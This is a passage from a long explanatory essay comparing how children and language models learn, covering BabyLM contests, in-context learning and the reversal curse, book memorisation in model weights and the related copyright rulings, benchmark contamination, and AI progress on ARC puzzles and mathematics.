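OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 500 billion tokens in 2020, and Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion in 2024. The table shows these figures divided by the human ones.

| Person | Words so far | GPT-3's tokens as a multiple | Llama 3's tokens as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 83,000 | 2,500,000 |
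| Five-year-old who hears a lot of speech | 60 million | 8,300 | 250,000 |
| Keen reader of 20 | 400 million | 1,250 | 37,500 |

The multiples are perhaps a quarter too high, because a token is often only part of a word, but that hardly matters at this scale. Frank points out that even a child who hears little speech can learn the rules of a new board game at school. A model trained on so little text could at best produce incoherent sentences and could not learn a new task from its prompt.

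But a model like Llama 3 also learns much that no child does, including several languages, law and programming. A fairer comparison is to train a model on only as many words as a child encounters and test it on things children learn from those words.

### The BabyLM contests

In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) bases the larger limit on an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. The official training text for the first contest included adults' speech to children, children's books, film subtitles and simple encyclopaedia articles.

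The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score nearly 90%.

The 2023 winner, a variant of BERT, scored 85% after training on 100 million words and 80% after training on 10 million. Llama 2, which had trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored 84%. However, the winner went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, for a total of 45 billion words. A child who hears 7 million words a year would need over 6,000 years to hear that many. BERT also has an advantage over a listener because it fills gaps using the words on both sides. Among the studies reviewed in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026),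 the best model that predicts each word only from the words before it was a GPT-2 trained on 100 million words, which scored 75%.

From 2025 the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge allowed models only about ten passes through the training text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry in the 100-million-word category beat the 2024 winner's design, which the organisers had retrained under the new limit. The organisers also tested models on the past tense of invented verbs, as Berko had tested children. Scores did not change for the first 10 to 50 million words and then began to rise.

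Models trained at this scale still fail to learn some grammar. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can", although "is" comes first. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky argue that children hear too few such sentences to learn this from examples, and so must be born with constraints on the grammars they consider. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on up to 50 million words barely beat chance on forming questions. They conclude that BabyLM results have neither refuted Chomsky's argument, as some researchers claim language models do, nor proved that innate grammar is necessary. Models from the 2024 contest did better on other constructions, including some that look identical to one another, according to *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025).

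Bazin and colleagues also looked at whether speech addressed to children helps models. In one study, GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP after training on 4.3 million words of conversations with children as after training on the same amount of Wikipedia text. In another, a mixture that included such speech worked better than Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this inconsistent benefit as a sign that children and models learn by different computations. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, because transcripts leave out tone of voice, pointing and the objects in view, which may be what makes this speech useful to children.

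The 2026 contest added a category in which entrants train one model on English, Dutch and Chinese. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes an entry that was in first place when they submitted it. It raised the average score over a range of tasks from 38.9 to 50.2, and about 9 of the 11 points came from preparing the text. Edman and Fraser joined short snippets into longer passages, then had an existing language model shorten them and translate the result into the other two languages. Children don't have a model to prepare their language input, and this one had itself learned from far more than 100 million words. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best scores in September 2026 on grammar tests of the BLiMP type were 81% for English, 82% for Dutch and 79% for Chinese.

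### What evolution and the senses add

Frank suggests several reasons why children need less language than models do. Evolution may have prepared infants to understand objects, people and events before they know any words. Children can also see, hear and touch many of the things people talk about, and adults speak to them in simple sentences and respond to what they say.

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, tested how much a fairly general network could learn from sight and speech together. A boy called Sam occasionally wore a light head camera between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Their 61 hours of video contained over 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances by people nearby, according to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and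 another did the same for each transcribed utterance. Training moved the two lists closer together if the frame and the utterance had occurred at the same time, and further apart otherwise.

The model learned many of the words for things in Sam's daily life and could apply them to new pictures. Brenden Lake, the senior author, told Scientific American that current models get more input than they need to generalise meaningfully. The study supports this for the names of visible things, which are among the easiest words to learn. If Sam was awake for 12 hours a day, the recordings covered about 1% of his waking time, so he had far more experience to learn from than the model, though the model went over its recordings hundreds of times.

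Evolution may have given babies a habit of seeing the world as separate objects, which leaves fewer possible meanings for each word. It cannot have given them the words, since a baby learns whatever language people speak nearby. *Objects Before Words* (2026) built this habit into a model of the same kind, which picked out objects and followed them over a short stretch of video before linking them to speech. The model was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than the 2024 model on a test of matching words and pictures. The gain is small, but it shows that such a starting point can help when speech and video match poorly.

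People born blind learn language, so sight cannot be essential for learning it. The BabyLM contests have not shown that pictures or interaction help models much. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that no entry trained with pictures beat the organisers' own models, and no entry that learned from a larger model's feedback beat the entries in the 100-million-word text category. But the 2025 contest received only one entry with pictures, and captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's surroundings.

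### How a prompt teaches a model

A trained model can learn something new through fine-tuning or from its prompt, which is called in-context learning. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and others at Anthropic traced much of in-context learning to attention heads they called induction heads. Suppose the prompt is "locomotive banana window ticket locomotive", with each word as one token.

1. In an early layer, an attention head adds information to each token about the token before it. The activations for "banana" now record that it follows "locomotive".
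2. The model has reached the second "locomotive" and has to predict what comes next. An induction head in a later layer looks for a token that followed "locomotive" earlier, and finds "banana".
3. The head copies information about "banana" to the current position, which makes "banana" more probable as the next token.

An attention head gives each token a matching score and divides its attention in proportion to e^score. If "banana" scores 5 and the other four tokens score 0, "banana" receives 148/(148 + 4), or 97%, of the attention. The weights contain only the procedure, so it works for pairs of words that never occurred together in training.

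Charpentier and colleagues cite Olsson's finding that induction heads develop only after a model has read 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A BabyLM model that makes ten passes through 100 million words reads only 1 billion, and the organisers found no robust in-context learning in models of this size. A child would need more than two centuries to hear 2.5 billion tokens, yet can follow the rules of a new game. However, the threshold applies to ordinary text, and suitable training can teach a similar skill with much less data. Lake and Baroni trained a small network on puzzles, and it learned to use invented words from a few examples.

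### The reversal curse

A fine-tuned model retains new information after the prompt is gone, but may be unable to use it in new ways. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and others fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give Hawthorne's name than a random one. Berglund and others called this the reversal curse. It also affected real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent (such as Tom Cruise's mother) 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

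The models probably fail to answer the reversed question because training only teaches them to predict what comes next. A sentence that starts with "Uriah Hawthorne" trains a model to produce the title after the name, but not the name after the title. When the sentence is in the prompt, a model can use attention to find either one from the other, and the models in the study could then answer the reversed question.

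In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and others compared learning from a prompt with learning by fine-tuning. They invented facts that no model could have been trained on, and gave them to a model in one of these two ways. In-context learning generalised more flexibly to several kinds of inference, including reversals. Fine-tuned models sometimes made reversals too, when the facts belonged to a larger structure of knowledge. The researchers then had a model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt and added those inferences to the fine-tuning text, which improved how well the fine-tuned model generalised.

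People do not always reverse what they learn either. Psychologists have long debated whether someone who learns to answer "banana" when given "locomotive" can answer "locomotive" equally well when given "banana". Researchers had to give models and people the same material before they could say that models generalise worse.

### Who is better at chess?

Simon Han and James McClelland, who had helped to develop the theory of complementary learning systems, taught people and models an invented ranking of five Americans by chess skill in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t* (2025). One version, from best to worst, was Lincoln, Einstein, Roosevelt, Presley and Kennedy. Learners saw only sentences about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein", and answered true or false. The four neighbouring pairs, each worded with both "better" and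 "worse", made eight sentences, and the two names in a pair always appeared in the same order.

The test covered all ten pairs in both orders and both wordings, for a total of 40 sentences. Some tested reversals ("Einstein is worse at chess than Lincoln"). Others required learners to combine sentences, for example, to work out that Lincoln is better than Roosevelt. In half of the rankings, Presley was above Einstein, contrary to what most people would expect.

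Seventy-two people went through the eight sentences 20 times, with feedback. Han and McClelland fine-tuned DeepSeek 67B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B on the sentences over 75 rounds. In a separate experiment, they put five repetitions of the sentences and their answers in the models' prompt. People took an average of ten repetitions to get more than 90% of the sentences right. Fine-tuning took 35, and in-context learning took no more than two.

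By the end, the fine-tuned models answered every learned sentence correctly, slightly better than people did. But on the whole test, which included the learned sentences, people scored 90% when Einstein stood above Presley and 86% when Presley stood above Einstein, while the fine-tuned models scored 79% and 73%. The models were at chance on reversals, as Berglund's results would predict. They did better at comparing the top name with the bottom one, probably because that takes no chain of reasoning, since the top name is always the better player in the learned sentences and the bottom name is always the worse.

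Models did better with the sentences in the prompt than after fine-tuning, but still worse than people, even when the models could write out their reasoning first. Unlike people, the models did significantly worse on some combinations when Presley stood above Einstein.

The researchers then asked the participants how they had done it. Of the 54 whose results they analysed, 29 said they had kept the whole ranking in mind while learning, and 37 said they had done so during the test, though no one had told them to. These "rankers" scored about ten percentage points higher than the others and took about the same time on every kind of question. The others seem to have remembered the sentences separately, and they took longer on reversals and most combinations.

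Next, Han and McClelland gave Llama 3.1 70B the ranking in the prompt, as a line of names in order. It then answered almost perfectly, and the length of its reasoning hardly varied between questions. When they gave it only the sentences relevant to each question, it did about as well as the people who hadn't formed a ranking, and wrote more when the names were further apart in the ranking. In-context learning therefore matched human performance once someone else had selected or reorganised the material.

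Han and McClelland conclude that people reorganise what they learn in ways that help them use it later, and that the models did not. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the researchers excluded the 18 participants who had not learned the sentences well enough, while every model passed. The evidence that people formed rankings is also partly self-report, and people who found the task easy may have been more likely both to notice the order and to score well. Current models, which have had much more training in reasoning, might well write down the ranking without being asked when the sentences are in the prompt. That would not help after fine-tuning on the eight sentences alone, because that training does not reward a model for putting the names in order.

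### Moving knowledge from the prompt to the weights

If a model's weights correspond to the slow-learning neocortex in McClelland's theory, fine-tuning on eight sentences is like teaching Rumelhart's network about the penguin alone. The theory predicts that a slow learner will do badly when taught this way, which fits the fine-tuned models' failure.

The prompt is a less convincing counterpart to the hippocampus. Han and McClelland argue that in-context learning can't fully explain human learning, because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. They propose a larger system that stores memories separately, retrieves the relevant ones, and uses something like in-context learning to reason about them and revise them. Research linking the hippocampus to inferences like the one about Lincoln and Roosevelt gives this proposal some support.

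Lampinen's method works a little like the replay in McClelland's theory, because it turns inferences made in the prompt into fine-tuning text.

Work on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from a stream of new data, also relies on replay. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Norman, Lake and Ren (2026) trained a model on a single pass through head-camera recordings in the order they were made, instead of shuffling and repeating them hundreds of times. Their system, BabyCL, keeps one store of past images and another of images paired with speech, and mixes items from both into its training. With the same amount of training, it learned the links between words and things better than other streaming methods. It also came much closer than they did to matching a model trained on all the data at once, but still did worse than that model.

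BabyCL makes the order of learning more like a child's, but the rankers did more than replay what they had seen. They turned eight sentences into one list. Lampinen's method comes closer to what the rankers did, since the model adds conclusions that the original text did not state. However, it does this only because researchers set it the task.

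## Books stored in model weights and the dispute over the word learning, from 2023

In 2023 the US Copyright Office asked for comments on generative AI. According to its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, Google replied that "there is no copy of the training data" in a model. OpenAI wrote that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and described weights as "large strings of numbers" that reflect statistical relationships between tokens. Publishers responded with examples of models reproducing their texts, including 500 cases in which a request for song lyrics produced a nearly identical copy.

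OpenAI conceded that a model may on rare occasions repeat an excerpt word for word, which it called "a bug, not a feature". Meta cited a study estimating that one model, GPT-J, had memorised about 1% of its training data. The Copyright Office thought that even 1% might not be trivial. GPT-J had trained on more than 200 million documents, so 1% is equivalent to over 2 million. Music publishers suing Anthropic later quoted an internal company report that models like Claude "memorize A LOT, like a LOT", as Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) recounts.

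The legal scholar James Grimmelmann and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper took a position between the two sides. The patterns a model learns can be very general, very specific or anything in between. Noam Chomsky made up the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as an example of grammatical nonsense, and it has since appeared in countless texts. When researchers gave Llama 3 the first word, it assigned "green" a probability of 20% and each later word more than 90%. Here the statistical relationship between the tokens amounts to the sentence itself, so OpenAI's description of weights can be accurate even if the weights contain a copy.

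### Two hundred books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of particular books 14 language models with public weights hold. They used 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. They chose half at random and the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

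For each passage of 100 tokens, they gave a model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

where each factor is the probability of one correct token, given everything before it. They then moved ten characters further into the book and repeated the calculation, which comes to about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. The product is tiny unless nearly every factor is close to 1. If the model gives each correct token 90%, *p* is only 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as recoverable if *p* was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

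To check that a model could not reach this level by guessing well, they ran the test on books published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, the most probable passage had a chance of about one in ten quadrillion, far below the threshold. They also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books. From one book it could recover only widely repeated quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible.

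The table shows how much of two novels lies in passages that a model would reproduce with at least the given probability. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, was one of the authors suing Meta.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
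| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Llama 3.1 70B had also memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. It had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% and 6% for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. But it had memorised less than 2% of most of the 200 books, and it could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. A model can therefore have a low average, the figure companies tend to cite, and still have memorised a complete book.

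The researchers also got Llama 3.1 70B to produce a nearly perfect copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book. They gave the model only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first sentence, and kept feeding it its own output. Their only other intervention was to add chapter headings where the model tended to end the text. They stress that this is an extreme case. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that some commercial models reproduced much of a few books, but most attempts yielded little.

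Memorisation is uneven partly because popular books and famous passages appear many times on the web. Models from different companies had memorised the same well-known passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Training choices also matter, since newer Llama models had generally memorised more of particular books than older ones of the same size.

### "Copy" against "learn"

In The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), the journalist Alex Reisner argues that such results undermine the idea that models learn. Companies say that a model takes in the patterns of language, as a person does. Reisner writes that a model instead "stores information and accesses it", and he prefers the term lossy compression. On this account, a language model is essentially a huge database of contexts, each with the tokens most likely to follow. Reisner also quotes Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, who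 said in 2022 that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could re-create any of them.

Reisner is right that the companies' statements of 2023 were too strong. A model that produces a whole novel from six tokens must hold the novel in its weights in some form, because the text can't come from anywhere else. But comparing the model to a database does not explain how it handles a sentence nobody has written before. Almost every long context is new, so a list of stored contexts would have no entry for it, yet the model still continues it sensibly. Mostaque's boast was also false, because Stable Diffusion is far too small to hold a copy of every training picture.

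The copyright scholar Matthew Sag, in *The Fallacy of Compression*, accepts that "compression" is correct as computer scientists use the word. He considers "abstraction" and "learning" equally valid, and thinks none of these words indicates how much detail a model keeps. People who hear "compression" think of JPEG and MP3 files, which they treat as equivalent to the originals. These formats discard the same kinds of information from every file, by rules that engineers fixed in advance, whereas a language model keeps information unevenly and in ways that are hard to predict.

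The difference between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* fits Sag's account better than Reisner's, because a compressed archive would have kept both books about equally well. But Sag's argument also applies to the word "learning". If the word doesn't specify how much detail a model keeps, a company that says its model learned from a book has not answered an author who asks whether the model still contains the book.

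Both Reisner and the companies take for granted that learning and keeping a copy exclude each other. People do both.

### What people keep word for word

A model that has stored a text may still have learned, since people who can learn also memorise whole books. The American actor John Basinger began memorising John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, which has 10,565 lines and more than 60,000 words, at the age of 58. He finished in 2001, after eight years, and recited all of it over three days. The psychologist John Seamon and colleagues tested Basinger when he was 74. They read him two lines from each of the poem's 12 books and asked for the next ten, and he did extremely well. Cooper and colleagues gave the models a similar test. Many Muslims memorise the whole Qur'an, which has about 77,000 words in Arabic, roughly the length of the first *Harry Potter* novel.

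The way people learn song lyrics is closer to how a model learns text, since it happens through repetition and often without trying. The psychologist David Rubin argued in 1995 that songs and epics survive word for word because rhyme, rhythm and meaning each rule out most of the words that might come next. A model that has memorised a text also assigns one continuation a far higher probability than the rest. But a novel has no rhyme or metre to help people remember it, and hardly anyone could recite a page of one after ordinary reading.

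People normally remember the gist of prose. In 1967 Jacqueline Sachs played people short passages and then asked whether a test sentence was identical to one they had heard. When tested immediately, they noticed most changes. After another 80 syllables, less than half a minute of speech, they still noticed changes in meaning, such as Galileo sending a letter instead of receiving it, but they did little better than chance if only the wording had changed. Psychologists such as Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna have since proposed that people store the wording and the gist separately, and that the wording fades faster.

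Remembering the gist also produces false memories. In 1995 Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read people lists of words such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream", which all relate to "sleep", but left out the word "sleep" itself. In their first experiment people recalled the missing word 40% of the time, and in the second, with longer lists, 55%.

Models make something like these errors too. Reisner describes GPT-4.1 paraphrasing a line from *A Game of Thrones*, keeping the pale shape among the trees but changing most of the other words. A person retelling the scene might do the same. Reisner treats the paraphrase as a further sign of copying, and a close paraphrase can infringe copyright. But it also suggests that the model did not simply store the sentence, since a stored copy would not replace "trees" with "trunks".

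Models also resemble people in how much their recall depends on the cue. Cooper and colleagues could recover about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. In 1966 Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone had people learn lists of words sorted into categories. Those given the category names at the test recalled many words that others could not. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that a memory can be available (stored) without being accessible, so a test with one kind of cue underestimates what someone remembers.

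The clearest difference is in how much exact wording people and models retain by default. A person who reads *1984* once remembers the story but forgets nearly all the sentences. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce far more of the text than people pick up incidentally, although no one set out to make it memorise the book. The comparison is uneven, however, because a popular novel may have appeared in the training data many times, both whole and in quotations. The psychological experiments and the extraction tests also used different materials, so they can't show how much a person would remember after as many exposures.

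### Schoolchildren in court

American copyright law allows some uses without permission as "fair use". Courts ask, among other things, whether the use transforms the work and whether it harms the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on books was fair use in the cases before them, but they disagreed about the comparison with human learning.

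In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors complained that Claude would lead to a flood of competing books. Judge William Alsup answered that they might as well complain about "training schoolchildren to write well". He did not apply this reasoning to the pirated copies that Anthropic had collected in a permanent library. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison, because a child taught to write cannot produce endless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. He still ruled for Meta because the authors had offered no evidence for what he called a "potentially winning argument" about the market, as Authors Alliance recounts.

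Alsup and Chhabria disagree about how models affect the market for books. Alsup's comparison of a model to a pupil holds if both affect that market in the same way, whatever goes on inside them. Chhabria objects to the scale and speed of the model's output.

Memorisation played only a small part in either case. Alsup accepted that Claude had memorised much of some books, but the plaintiffs had not claimed that users received infringing copies. Chhabria relied on expert testimony that Llama could reproduce no more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. Cooper and colleagues' findings are consistent with that testimony for most of these books, but fit it badly for *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff. Using longer prompts, they could recover most of his book from Llama 3.1 70B in pieces. Because memorisation varies so much between books, they think authors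 will struggle to bring such claims as one class.

A model that reproduces passages from books may still fall under fair use. Authors Alliance, an organisation of writers who favour wide access to their work, compares these passages to the extracts in Google Books. Google scanned whole books but displayed only short parts of them, and a US appeals court ruled in 2015 that this was fair use because the extracts could not replace the books. Cooper and colleagues see a difference, because people can sometimes get long passages from a model, but they add that there are easier ways to find a pirated book.

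### Munich and London

Two European courts reached opposite conclusions, within a week of each other, about whether a model contained copies of the works it was trained on. On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty had dropped its main copyright claims by the end of the trial because it could not show that any of the training took place in Britain, and because Stability AI had agreed to block the prompts Getty complained about, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*. The remaining copyright question was whether the Stable Diffusion model was itself an infringing copy that Stability AI had imported. The judge held that an infringing copy must at some time have contained or stored the work, and that this model never had, according to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*. Getty took the case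 to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

On 11 November the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. The case concerned nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of their lyrics in response to prompts as simple as "What are the lyrics to" a song, according to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*. OpenAI argued that its models reflect patterns across all their training data, and that users cause the output through their prompts. The court thought the lyrics were too long and complex to have been reproduced by coincidence. It held that a text can be fixed in a set of probability values as well as in ordinary writing, and that GEMA did not have to show where in the model the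 lyrics are stored. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the probabilities of the tokens in the memorised lyrics were often close to 100%.

OpenAI has appealed. In April 2026 it repeated that the ruling misunderstood its models, which it says keep no copies that anyone could simply call up, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). Later that year the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, whose music-generating model had produced pieces that largely matched well-known songs in melody, harmony and rhythm, as Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright* reports. Suno said the ruling mischaracterised its technology and that it was considering an appeal. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges again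 compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, and describes the decision as directly contradicting the London ruling.

The rulings contradict each other partly because the courts had different evidence. In Munich, the model reproduced the lyrics on request. In London, Getty had withdrawn its claim about outputs, so the judge did not have to decide whether any of them copied its photographs. The statement that Stable Diffusion stores no training pictures is wrong as a general description, since researchers have recovered some, but it may still be true of nearly all the photographs in Getty's library. Sag's objection also applies to the Munich court's comparison with JPEG, which suits the nine songs but would mislead about the great majority of texts in the training data.

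### Whether the weights contain the book

Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who worked on the study of 200 books, told The Atlantic that he wasn't sure whether a model contains a copy or "a set of instructions that allows us to create a copy on the fly". According to a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, the US Copyright Office's view is that if a model reproduces a text that was not in its prompt, the text must exist in some form in the weights.

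Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts, which have not yet decided the point, to be more practical and find a copy only if it is straightforward to get the work out of the model. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in such cases, though he says he had no clients as of July 2026. On this test, Llama 3.1 70B contains *Harry Potter* but not *Sandman Slim*. A passage with a probability of 0.1% would probably also fail the test, since it takes about a thousand attempts to produce once, and someone without the book could not tell which attempt was correct.

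The outcome matters because companies publish weights as files. If the weights count as a copy of a novel, so does every download, and people downloaded Llama 3.1 70B about 105,000 times from one website in May 2025. US courts can award up to $150,000 per infringed work and order the destruction of illegal copies. Lemley and Cooper find their own prediction unsatisfying as policy. One odd consequence is that if someone found a better prompt, a model could come to contain a book without any change to its weights.

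The practical test that Lemley and Cooper expect from the courts is less odd to a researcher on memory, because it is close to the one psychologists use. Psychologists can find out what a person remembers only by testing what a cue brings back, and Hopfield's network has likewise stored a pattern if a cue brings the pattern back. The legal and psychological tests serve different purposes, however. Lemley and Cooper also warn that "memorization" is a technical term in machine learning and does not mean that a model studies like a student before an exam.

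Copyright law also treats a text in a person's memory differently from the same text in a file. In 1976 a US court found that George Harrison had unknowingly copied the Chiffons' "He's So Fine" in his song "My Sweet Lord". Such lapses are common. In a 1989 study by Alan Brown and Dana Murphy, groups of people took turns naming members of a category, and between 3% and 9% of the responses repeated someone else's as if they were new. Harrison was liable for releasing his song, not for remembering the earlier one. A model's weights can themselves be an infringing copy, because anyone can duplicate and sell them.

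A model could learn exactly as people do and still be an illegal copy of a book it has memorized. Getty's defeat in London does not imply that Stable Diffusion learned from photographs as a painter would, because the judge only had to decide whether the model's weights contained the photographs.

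## Whether recombining training data can yield new knowledge, from 2023

A model that never returned an exact copy could still be limited to rearranging what it had read. By 2023, when chatbots could write a passable essay on almost any subject, this had become a common reason to doubt that they would ever discover anything. The argument has two premises:

1. Everything a model produces recombines things from its training data.
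2. Recombining known things yields nothing new.

The argument that a model cannot produce new knowledge assumes that models only recombine pieces of their training data, and that recombination cannot yield new knowledge. Whether the first assumption is true depends on the size of the pieces. If they are letters, it is true of everyone who writes in English. If they are paragraphs, it is false of most text that models write. Small image generators, which combine patches of their training images, fall somewhere in between. The second assumption is false even in mathematics, where every proof combines axioms and earlier theorems by known rules. A theorem follows from the axioms whether or not anyone has proved it, but people learn that it is true only when someone finds the right combination.

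### Three kinds of creativity

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a tiny solar system. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within accepted rules, as a chess player does with a new opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules, as nineteenth-century mathematicians did when they developed new geometries by dropping Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

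Much human invention combines things that already exist. Hyejin Youn and others studied US patents from 1790 to 2010 and found that new kinds of technology had become rare, while inventors kept finding new combinations of existing ones. So even if models only recombine their training data, they could still invent things the way many people do.

A narrower objection is that models never transform anything. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* describes the view that AI does well on problems someone could solve by reading the whole literature and combining its insights, but does not make truly novel leaps. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind summarized this as "LLMs can't jump."

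### Questions whose answers are on the web

A correct answer is not evidence of discovery if the answer was in the model's training data. Developers train models on much of the web, which includes many of the tests that researchers use to compare models, often with the answers. Researchers call this problem benchmark contamination.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried three ways of detecting it in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They used six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

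- They searched the web for 513 of the questions. For 13.8% of them, the results contained the right answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences.
- They had GPT-4o reword 100 questions. The models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on paraphrases, and to 54.5% when the question described its subject indirectly instead of naming it.
- They hid one word of a question, or one of the wrong answers, and asked the models to restore it. The models restored the exact word 47% of the time and at least half of the wrong answer 46% of the time.

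Reddy and Karmakar conclude that the models had memorised most of the questions, but their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. A model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. Rewording can make a question harder, and GPT-4o scored nine percentage points higher on its own paraphrases than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, barely better than guessing, and restored none of the missing words, so something probably went wrong in its testing.

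Testing models on newly written questions is a cleaner check. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about a thousand school mathematics problems in the style of a popular test. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems than on the old ones, but the strongest did about equally well on both.

Solving a problem listed as open does not always show that a model has produced new knowledge. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that others had already published.

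### Puzzles built to be new

In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to make memorisation useless. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, one before a change and one after it. The solver has to work out the rule, such as "every coloured square falls to the bottom", and apply it to another grid. The puzzles in the final test are secret.

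GPT-4o solved about 5% of the ARC-AGI puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, solved 76% within the contest's cost limit and 88% with far more computing. A harder version followed in March 2025. The average person scored 60% on it and the reasoning models of the time scored in single digits, but by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 85%.

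These scores show that models can apply rules to grids they have never seen, but the puzzles were no longer entirely unfamiliar. The foundation that runs the contest noticed that Gemini 3 referred to the colours ARC assigns to each number, although the prompt had not mentioned colours. It took this as a strong sign that the model's training data included ARC puzzles.

The third version, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the goal as well as the rules. People could finish the games, but the leading models at the time scored under 1% on a scale that penalises wasted moves. Those models predate most of the systems that produced the mathematics described below, so the score shows only how AI did when the test began.

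### From FunSearch to a better arrangement of points

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, was an early case of a language model helping to find something that mathematicians did not know. One problem it was applied to involved cap sets. A cap set is a set of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three points forming a line. Three different points form a line if their values in each coordinate add up to a multiple of 3. In two dimensions, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) form a cap set, but adding (2, 2) completes a line with (0, 0) and (1, 1).

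FunSearch had a language model write short programs that build cap sets by deciding which points to add next. Another program ran them, scored the resulting sets and put the best programs back into the prompt for the model to improve. After many rounds, it found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest known had 496. Most of the model's suggestions were useless, and the scoring program discarded them.

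For a while, models did little in mathematics without such help. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt still judged that they could solve only problems of about contest difficulty (Alberto, 2026, *The Month AI Conquered Math*). In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

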